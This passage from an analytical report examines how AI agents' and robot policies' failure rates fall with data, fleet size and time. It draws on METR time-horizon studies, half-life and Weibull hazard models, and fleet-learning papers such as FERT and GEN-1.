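Robot models can level off in the same way. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early as the data grew, while those with seven billion kept improving.

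Generalist took large models trained on different amounts of this data and gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks. It then measured how far the models' predicted movements were from the recorded ones. This next-action error followed Kaplan's formula, with no floor, on tasks such as sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes.

Generalist measured success rates separately, in blind comparisons on real robots, and found that more initial training raised them. The best models, which also had over 550 hours of task-specific data, reached up to 99% in some cases. GEN-0 is good evidence that more data helps a robot model predict movements, and some evidence that it makes the robot fail less often. But Generalist fitted no curve to the success rates, so there is no estimate of how much data would cut a 1% failure rate to 0.1%.

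Training data differs from the experience in most of the earlier cases. A car plant can apply what it learned from one car to the next, whereas researchers often draw a scaling curve by training separate models on different amounts of data. They choose those amounts, so improvements that come with time can't be mistaken for the effect of data, as they can be for the effect of experience in a factory's records.

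However, the data often record what people did rather than the model's own failures, whereas engineers used a prototype's failures to identify which faults to repair. Answering a billion questions has no lasting effect on a model unless its developers use the records in training. Hours of data also differ in usefulness. Generalist found that quality and variety mattered more than volume.

### From single steps to whole tasks

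Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability e, and a single failure ruins the task. If the steps fail independently, the chance of success is

(1 − e)^n

For a task with 100 steps, the success rate is about 0.6% when the error rate per step (e) is 5%, 37% when e is 1%, and 90% when e is 0.1%.

A smooth curve for single steps can therefore produce a very different curve for whole tasks. In the next table, the error per step follows a power law with an exponent of 0.30, so it halves with each tenfold increase in data. The last column gives the exponent an analyst would measure for task failures between each row and the one above.

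| Data (relative) | Error per step | Task success | Task failure | Exponent for task failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 99.4% | – |
| 10 | 2.5% | 8% | 92% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.25% | 28% | 72% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 53% | 47% | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.31% | 73% | 27% | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.16% | 86% | 14% | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 92% | 8% | 0.28 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would think that data hardly helped. By the last rows the exponent is close to 0.30, because when failures are rare the task failure rate is approximately n·e and so has the same exponent as the step errors. For a system that still fails often, plotting the negative logarithm of the success rate gives a nearly straight line from the start:

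−ln(success rate) = −n·ln(1 − e) ≈ n·e

The same arithmetic may explain some abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In 18 of Sartor and Thompson's 275 comparisons of dataset size, a robot model never succeeded with the smallest dataset but did with larger ones. A robot with a true success rate of 0.6% has an 89% chance of failing every attempt in a test of 20. A score of zero therefore can't show whether the robot is making progress on the individual steps.

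The formula underestimates the success rate of any agent that can notice and undo its mistakes. If an agent with a 5% error rate per step catches nine in ten of its errors in time, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%. The formula also underestimates success when errors cluster, because 20 errors caused by one misunderstanding ruin one attempt rather than many.

The relationship between prediction error and e is also unclear. A robot's hand can be a few millimetres from the recorded position without dropping the cup, and a language model can choose a different word without changing the answer. Prediction error could fall for a long time with no effect on task success, or a small further fall could bring many movements within tolerance at once.

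### Failure rates in robot studies

Sartor and Thompson avoided this problem by fitting curves to the task failure rate itself. They searched 327 papers on robots that use large AI models and found that 13% compared different amounts of data, model sizes or computing budgets. To each comparison with at least three data points, they fitted a power law with a floor:

f(D) = (A/D)^b + E

The studies of training data measured experience as the number of demonstrations, recorded movements or episodes, which ranged from one to a million. The exponents averaged 0.276 over 131 comparisons (95% confidence interval 0.236 to 0.317), with a median of 0.217. The average corresponds to a learning rate of 17%, almost the same as the rate for defects at the car plant Levitt and colleagues studied.

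| Comparisons of dataset size | Number | Average exponent | Data needed for a tenfold cut, with no floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | about 370 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | about 2.8 million times |
| Real robots | 24 | 0.357 | about 630 times |
| Simulated robots | 72 | 0.262 | about 6,600 times |

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks matters most for anyone who wants to use these robots in new places. Sartor and Thompson also warn that robotics studies often test models on conditions that overlap with the training data, which makes the models look better than they are. More varied data may help. Lin and colleagues, in a study that Sartor and Thompson review, measured data by the number of different objects and environments instead of the number of demonstrations, and found exponents of 0.446 to 0.844.

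Most of these robots were far from reliable. The best success rate in each comparison averaged 67%. If the failure rate fell at the average exponent and had no floor, cutting it from 33% to 1% would take about 300,000 times as much data.

The evidence that failures follow a power law is weaker than the paper suggests. Its power laws explained a median of 93% of the variation in the data comparisons, against 60% for straight lines. But a power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, one more than a straight line. With only three data points, as in many of these studies, it can often fit them exactly.

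Three data points also provide very little information about the exponent. Suppose researchers train a robot on 10, 32 and 100 demonstrations and test it 50 times at each of these amounts.

| Failures in 50 trials, in order | Exponent | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 23, 17 | 0.13 | −38% (impossible) |
| 30, 22, 17 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 30, 21, 17 | 0.70 | 28% |

A difference of one failure in the middle test determines whether the robot seems to keep improving slowly or to improve quickly and then plateau. The typical comparison covered only a tenfold range of data, so few could have revealed a floor in the failure rate. Sartor and Thompson also kept only the 87% of comparisons with exponents between 0 and 1, which excluded the fastest improvements and the cases where more data made the robot worse. Their average is reasonable evidence that more data reduces robots' failures with diminishing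 returns, but not that the decline follows any particular curve.

### A half-life for AI agents

Software tasks give a longer record. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. They measured each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success against task length and used it to find the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, while the 80% horizon was only 15 minutes.

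Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a simple explanation. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h, its half-life, is the 50% horizon. This is the many-step formula with very small steps. If an agent succeeds at half of all one-day tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days.

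Under this rule, the time horizon shrinks sharply as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by another factor of ten. An agent with a half-life of one hour could do only 52-second tasks with 99% reliability. Since horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about four years after they reached 50%, and that each further nine would take about two more years.

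The rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio was 0.25, and the difference was within the margin of error.

People did not fit the rule of a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where the rule would give 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the average may combine results from people of different ability.

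Better statistics have since counted against the simple version for agents too. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale. When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports Hamilton's estimates of κ, which are between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepts the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better than the half-life rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

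One would look for high reliability on those shorter tasks. The table shows the longest task an agent could do at each success rate if its 50% horizon were one hour.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |

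The bottom row extrapolates the curve too far to be taken literally. With κ at 0.37, the same calculation gives a person with a one-hour horizon 99% reliability only on tasks of 0.04 seconds, which is absurd. The curve describes how average success varies across a collection of tasks, most of which have success rates far from 99%.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a failure rate can fall either because agents become safer as they work or because some tasks are harder than others, and that horizon data alone can't separate the two explanations.

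Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% at two hours, 36% at four and 25% at eight. If it had a constant failure rate and the same 58% success at one hour, its success rate would be 34% at two hours, 11% at four and 1% at eight. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the group with the eight-hour half-life, much as slow learners and rare faults came to dominate the averages in earlier cases.

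METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, rather than a 50% chance of success on each one.

Users who could tell in advance which tasks a model always completes could delegate far longer tasks than the half-life rule allows. But METR now runs each task six times, which is too few to show that a model always succeeds, because six successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%.

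Coding agents' success at OpenAI also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use these agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

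Mixing tasks of different difficulty can even produce a power law where there is no learning at all. Let an agent try each task k times, and count a failure only if every try fails. For a task with success probability p, the chance of that is (1 − p)^k, an exponential decline. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which soon becomes a power law with an exponent of 1. Now take a collection like GPT-5's, in which a third of tasks always succeed, a third never do and the rest are spread evenly. The failure rate after k tries is

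1/3 + (1/3)·1/(k + 1)

The share of tasks still unsolved starts at 50%, falls to 36% after ten tries and levels off at 33%. It looks like an experience curve with a floor, but the agent is no better at the tenth try than at the first. A chart of failures against attempts shows learning only if each attempt is scored separately.

### How long the tasks are now

METR's measured horizons have grown quickly, though its set of tasks has changed along the way.

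| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The last row comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

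The individual time horizons are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the set. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest, and Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that they changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

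Difficulty does not rise by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This is hard to reconcile with the constant failure rate of the half-life rule, under which an agent that succeeded at 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only 21% of 30-minute tasks.

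METR plots all these horizons against the date rather than a measure of experience, so they do not give an exponent for Wright's law. Under the half-life rule, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, failures on a given short task fall about tenfold a year. By Sahal's identity, the exponent would be 1 if training data grew tenfold a year over the same period and 1.7 if it grew fourfold, whether or not the data caused the improvement.

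### Whether reliability keeps pace

METR found that the 80% horizon grew almost as fast as the 50% horizon, with doubling times of 213 and 212 days respectively in the original data. As Ord points out, if the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the failure rate per minute must be falling by that factor throughout the task. Reliability would then be improving as fast as average success, but with a delay.

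METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and much shorter ones. By the 3/n rule, showing 99% reliability at a given length takes about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure, and the whole set has only 228. Faulty tasks also matter more at this level, because if 2% of them are broken, no model can score above 98%.

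The agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a floor could leave both intact. Suppose 15% of tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because the agent misunderstands the request, and the rest follow the half-life rule:

S(t) = 0.85 × 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then 0.77h and the 80% horizon is 0.09h, so both double when h doubles. But the agent's success rate stays below 90% even on the shortest tasks, however large h becomes.

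Records from real work are much less encouraging than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at which their models succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Naam also converted the same models' general benchmark scores into METR's units, and the predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

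Part of that gap comes from how success is defined. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. With the 15% floor above, removing those tasks would lengthen the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.7 but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.3. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a sizeable part of a gap measured at 80%, but at that rate they would not explain all of it.

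Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. The data cover only four months at one company, and the tasks may have changed as researchers gave the models harder work. That could slow the horizon's growth, just as a self-driving car's disengagement rate rises when its developer moves the tests downtown.

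## Robot fleets that learn from their own work

Most of the robot models that Sartor and Thompson reviewed learned from recordings of people, but a fleet of robots can also learn from its own attempts at a job, much as a car plant learns from the cars it builds. In October 2026 engineers at the robot maker AgiBot, Tsinghua University and Infinigence AI reported on up to 96 robots sharing one policy, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. They tested one job at more fleet sizes than the others, and on that job failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of robots. The exponent was near 1, a far steeper decline than the car plant's 0.3, but this estimate is based on few failures and a single training run at each fleet size.

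### Copying successes, searching with failures

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on five tabletop jobs: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Each job had its own policy, which first copied human demonstrations and then learned from people who took over when a robot was about to fail. After that, the fleet learned only from its own attempts.

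A failed attempt doesn't reveal which movement would have worked. The team's method, called FERT, therefore looks for cases where a robot got through a similar situation. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches the fleet's recent successes for the stretches that look most alike, allowing for differences in speed. It keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second on either side, and makes training more likely to use the movements in them:

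new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap with the matches

The policy then learns to imitate only successful movements, sampled in proportion to their priority. Situations that often end in failure trigger the most searches, so the policy trains on them most.

With 16 robots packing phones, the policy trained with the search failed in 16 of 120 test attempts. When the team switched the search off and trained on all recent successes equally, the policy failed in 43.

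People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, reset the table and watched for safety problems. In one 96-robot run, which lasted just under seven hours excluding lunch, the fleet made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. If judging and resetting took half a minute per attempt, those two tasks would keep about 12 people busy. The work doesn't shrink as the policy improves, because people have to reset the table after successful attempts too. A real packing line would not have to unpack each box, but a person or machine would still need to check it.

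The team tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data, without human help. A phone-packing attempt failed if the robot skipped a step, missed a grasp three times in a row or made no progress for more than eight seconds. The policy trained on 96 robots succeeded in 98.3% of its phone-packing attempts, compared with 75% for six people operating the robots by remote control under the same criteria.

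### An exponent near 1

Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so the number of robots can serve as a proxy for total robot-hours.

| Robots | Phone-packing failures in 120 attempts | Failure rate | Exponent since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 59 | 49.2% | – |
| 8 | 35 | 29.2% | 0.75 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.3% | 1.13 |
| 32 | 9 | 7.5% | 0.83 |
| 64 | 6 | 5.0% | 0.58 |
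| 96 | 2 | 1.7% | 2.71 |

*Learning from Fleet Experience* does not fit a curve to these results, so the exponents here were calculated for this report from the paper's failure counts. An unweighted straight-line fit to the six points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.99. That is a learning rate of 50%, so ten times as many robots would cut failures about tenfold.

Equal weighting gives the 2 failures in the last row as much influence as the 59 in the first. Weighting each point by its number of failures lowers the exponent to 0.91 and the learning rate to 47%. A tenfold cut then takes about 13 times as much experience. Random variation in the test attempts alone gives the 0.91 exponent a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. Without the 96-robot point, the equally weighted exponent is 0.86.

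The exponent also depends on how failure is measured, because the smallest fleet's policy failed about half the time. Fitting the odds of failure instead of the failure rate raises the equally weighted exponent from 0.99 to 1.17. The job has ten steps, and if they were independent and equally hard, the failure rate per step would fall from 6.5% to 0.17%, with an exponent of 1.07.

All of these figures are far above the average of 0.28 that Sartor and Thompson found when researchers gave robot models more data. One possible reason is that the fleet's own failures determined what it practised, whereas many added demonstrations cover things the robot can already do. Removing faults one by one also produces an exponent of 1 when every tenfold band of failure rates contains the same number of faults. The match may be a coincidence, though, since retraining a policy changes its behaviour everywhere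 instead of removing individual faults.

### Why the curve may not continue

Two failures in 120 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate from 0.5% to 5.9%, a range that includes the 5.0% measured with 64 robots. If the two fleets had produced equally good policies, the larger fleet would still come out ahead by at least this much about one time in seven by chance.

Improvement seemed to be slowing before that last point. A curve with a floor of 3% and an exponent of 1.15 fits the first five points well and predicts a failure rate of 4.2% with 96 robots. A policy with that failure rate would have about a one-in-nine chance of failing at most twice in 120 attempts. The data therefore can't rule out a floor of 3%, which would make it impossible even to halve the 64-robot failure rate.

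Each row also comes from a separate training run, so the 96-robot policy never passed through the 64-robot stage. The team did only one run per fleet size, so it has no measure of how much the results would vary between repeated runs. Small changes to the method can also greatly affect the number of failures. In the experiments with 16 robots, sending the updated policy to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500 raised failures from 16 to 30. Lowering the 0.88 in the priority formula to 0.8 raised them to 35, the same number as with 8 robots.

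The results are harder to reconcile with a power law when the starting policy is included. Every run started from the same policy, which failed in 25 of 120 attempts. Failures rose to 59 after training with four robots and to 35 after training with eight, so only fleets of 16 or more improved the policy. Part of the measured decline in failures therefore comes from larger fleets harming the policy less. The paper suggests that small fleets didn't collect enough varied successes to cover the situations in which the policy failed. FERT also doesn't reuse the original demonstrations, so a narrow set of new successes may have displaced earlier skills.

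Fitting only the four fleets that improved on the starting policy gives a weighted exponent of 0.88, but the 95% range widens to 0.3–1.4. That range includes both the car plant's rate and rates much faster than that of any prototype-testing programme.

The starting point for counting experience is also unclear. Before FERT started, the team had collected 978 phone-packing attempts with human corrections, about as many as ten robots make in one run. Adding ten robots to every fleet size to account for them raises the equally weighted exponent from 0.99 to 1.5.

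### More robots or more hours?

A larger fleet provides variety as well as more hours. Robots of the same model differ slightly in their hardware and calibration, and a policy trained on one of them can learn its quirks. In the study's earlier training stage, which used human corrections, training on a single robot cut success at stool assembly from 63% to 2% on the two test robots. The paper suggests that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

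Running a small fleet for longer might not have the same effect as adding robots. The team tested each FERT policy after its training had converged, which suggests that more hours with the same robots would have added little. If so, the exponent describes the effect of adding robots much better than the effect of running existing ones for longer.

An earlier AgiBot system gives some evidence that more robots can substitute for more time, at least in small fleets. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the time needed to reach a given success rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots. After three hours, success was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four. The failure rate therefore fell from 19.5% to 7.5%, an exponent of 0.69 in fleet size, though two points can't show the shape of a curve.

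The differences between robots also limit what we can conclude from the 96-robot test. During that fleet's training run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Two test robots are a small sample when robots vary this much, however many attempts each one makes. The test also used the same kind of robot for the same job, so it does not show how well the policy would work with a different phone or box.

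### The other four jobs

The other jobs had fewer fleet sizes. The table gives failures in 120 attempts and exponents from equally weighted fits.

| Job | Starting policy | After training, by number of robots | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging flowers | 2 | 4 robots: 4; 8 robots: 1; 16 robots: 1 | 1.0 |
| Folding clothes | 17 | 4 robots: 20; 8 robots: 7; 16 robots: 2 | 1.7 |
| Charging a phone | 48 | 2 robots: 72; 4 robots: 12; 8 robots: 6; 16 robots: 3 | 1.5 |
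| Assembling a stool | 22 | 8 robots: 30; 16 robots: 9; 32 robots: 8 | 0.95 |

These results support the general finding that larger fleets produce more reliable policies, but they add little support for an exponent of 1. One more failure with 16 robots would halve the exponent for flowers. The exponent for phone charging falls from 1.5 to 1.0 if the fit leaves out the two-robot run. In stool assembly, almost all the improvement came between 8 and 16 robots, and doubling the fleet again removed only one failure. The failure rate could have reached a floor near 7%, or the small improvement could be chance.

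On all five jobs, the smallest fleet had more failures than the policy it started from. The difference is too large to attribute to chance only for phone charging and phone packing, but a company with a handful of robots can't assume that training them on their own work will help.

### When people supply the corrections

In the earlier training stage, people watched the robots and took over when needed, a method called HG-DAgger. More robots helped at first, but the gains stopped on three of the five jobs.

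| Job | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packing a phone | 118 | 81 | 42 | 39 |
| Assembling a stool | 118 | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| Charging a phone | 119 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Folding clothes | 28 | 23 | 17 | – |
| Arranging flowers | 17 | 11 | 2 | – |

The figures are again failures in 120 attempts. In phone packing, the exponent is 0.95 between four and eight robots but 0.11 between eight and 16. In stool assembly, failures nearly doubled when the fleet grew from eight robots to 16.

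*Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots well. If so, the larger fleets gathered less useful experience than their size implies. FERT avoids this problem because it needs only a verdict on each attempt. But the two methods also started from different policies and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't prove that human attention was the limit.

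### Sixteen robots, eight jobs

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) described 16 AgiBot robots that shared one policy for eight jobs, from restocking grocery shelves to making tea and cocktails. The system used reinforcement learning, which estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success and shifts the policy towards movements with better chances. It learned from successes, failures and the corrections people made when they had to step in.

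| Training so far | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 337 hours of demonstrations | 76% |
| All 653 hours of recorded data, including failures | 88% |
| The same, plus about 60 robot-hours of live work | 95% |

Wang and colleagues report scores for these three stages but not for successive amounts of live work, so there is no experience curve to fit. The three stages can't substitute for one. The live work added 9% to the total hours and cut the shortfall from 12% to 5%. If all hours counted equally, that would be an exponent of about 10, but the next 9% is unlikely to cut the shortfall by the same proportion. An hour in which the current policy tries the actual job evidently improves it far more than an hour of old recordings.

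The learning method also matters. With a similar 60 robot-hours of live work, HG-DAgger raised the average from the demonstration-only policy's 76% to 85%. That cut the shortfall by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.4 for the live stage of reinforcement learning.

For the four longest jobs, judges gave each step a full point, half a point for a small imperfection or one retry, or nothing, so the scores are not quite success rates. The final policy averaged 91% on these jobs. If a job had six independent steps and every lost point were an outright failure, the robot would complete only 57% of attempts, but if all the lost points came from imperfections and retries, it could complete every one.

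### Counting calls for help

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured human interventions directly. Their robots work without constant supervision. Software compares each attempt with successful demonstrations and calls for a person if the attempt strays too far from all of them. The robot backs up to an earlier position while the person restores the scene, and then the person shows it what to do.

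The team tested this on four jobs, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel, over three rounds of work with retraining between rounds. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier method that needs someone to watch all the time. ARMADA's fall was more than twice as large. The paper's summary calls this a more than twofold reduction, but the interventions did not necessarily halve. ARMADA also needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve.

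A fall in percentage points doesn't determine an exponent without the starting rate. A 23-point fall removes 29% of interventions if the rate starts at 80%, but 58% if it starts at 40%. Three rounds would also be too few to tell a power law from an exponential curve.

What counts as an intervention could also change over time, as it did with self-driving cars. The team reset the alarm threshold at the start of each round, using 30 attempts by the latest policy. A looser threshold would reduce calls for help even if the robot made as many mistakes as before. But success rates rose by an average of 25.9 points over the same rounds, so the policies did improve.

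In some of the remaining failures, the robots misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Wenye Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to ambiguous images and think that more corrections of the robot's movements can't fully prevent them. If they're right, this kind of practice can reduce the failure rate only to a certain floor, which better cameras or vision software might lower.

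### GEN-1's jump from 64% to 99%

The largest reported gain comes from the company Generalist's comparison of its GEN-1 model, announced in April 2026, with its predecessor, GEN-0. Each result used only about an hour of data from the robot itself, after much longer training on recordings of people wearing sensors.

| Job | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
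| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average success | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the recorded data grew from 270,000 hours at GEN-0's launch to more than half a million. If data alone had caused the improvement, the exponent would be about 5.8, and each doubling of the data would remove 98% of failures. That is far too steep to be the effect of more hours alone, as is the exponent of about 10 for the 16-robot fleet's live work.

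Generalist's GEN-1 also used more computing power, better training algorithms, reinforcement learning, new forms of human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Without versions that changed only one of these, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It is good evidence that the newer system is more reliable, but it provides no single quantity of experience for the horizontal axis of an experience curve.

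Generalist also showed GEN-1 working for long stretches without intervention. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, folded 200 boxes and packed over 100 phones. By the 3/n rule, those runs are compatible with failure rates of up to about 0.17%, 1.5% and 3%, assuming the company did not pick its best runs. A robot with a 99% success rate has a 13% chance of completing 200 attempts in a row, so ten such runs would probably include at least one without a failure.

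### Robots at work

A company that operates robots mainly needs to know how often people have to help the robots, and whether that rate falls over the years. None of the studies or company accounts above gives a long-running commercial record of interventions per hour.

The best commercial figures are rough. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots in industry, homes and transport for the research group Epoch AI. Based on interviews with roboticists, they put the reliability of warehouse picking at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows varied goods, calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle.

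A robot making 360 picks an hour would need help 3.6 times an hour at the lower figure and about once every three hours at the higher one. Warehouses achieve these rates partly by keeping the work simple and arranging the surroundings to suit the robot. Rivière and Denain find that reliability drops as jobs become more complex or places more variable. Interventions could therefore rise even as a company's robots improve, if it gives them harder work.

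Robots also need help for reasons that practice at the job doesn't address. The 96-robot training run had 30 equipment incidents in 660 robot-hours, including lost network connections, computers running out of memory, flat batteries and faulty joints. That is about one per 328 attempts, compared with one packing failure per 60 attempts for the finished policy. If further learning cut packing failures tenfold, to one per 600 attempts, equipment would become the main reason for stopping. The combined rate of packing failures and equipment incidents would fall only about fourfold, from 2.0% of attempts to 0.47%, unless engineers also made the equipment more reliable.
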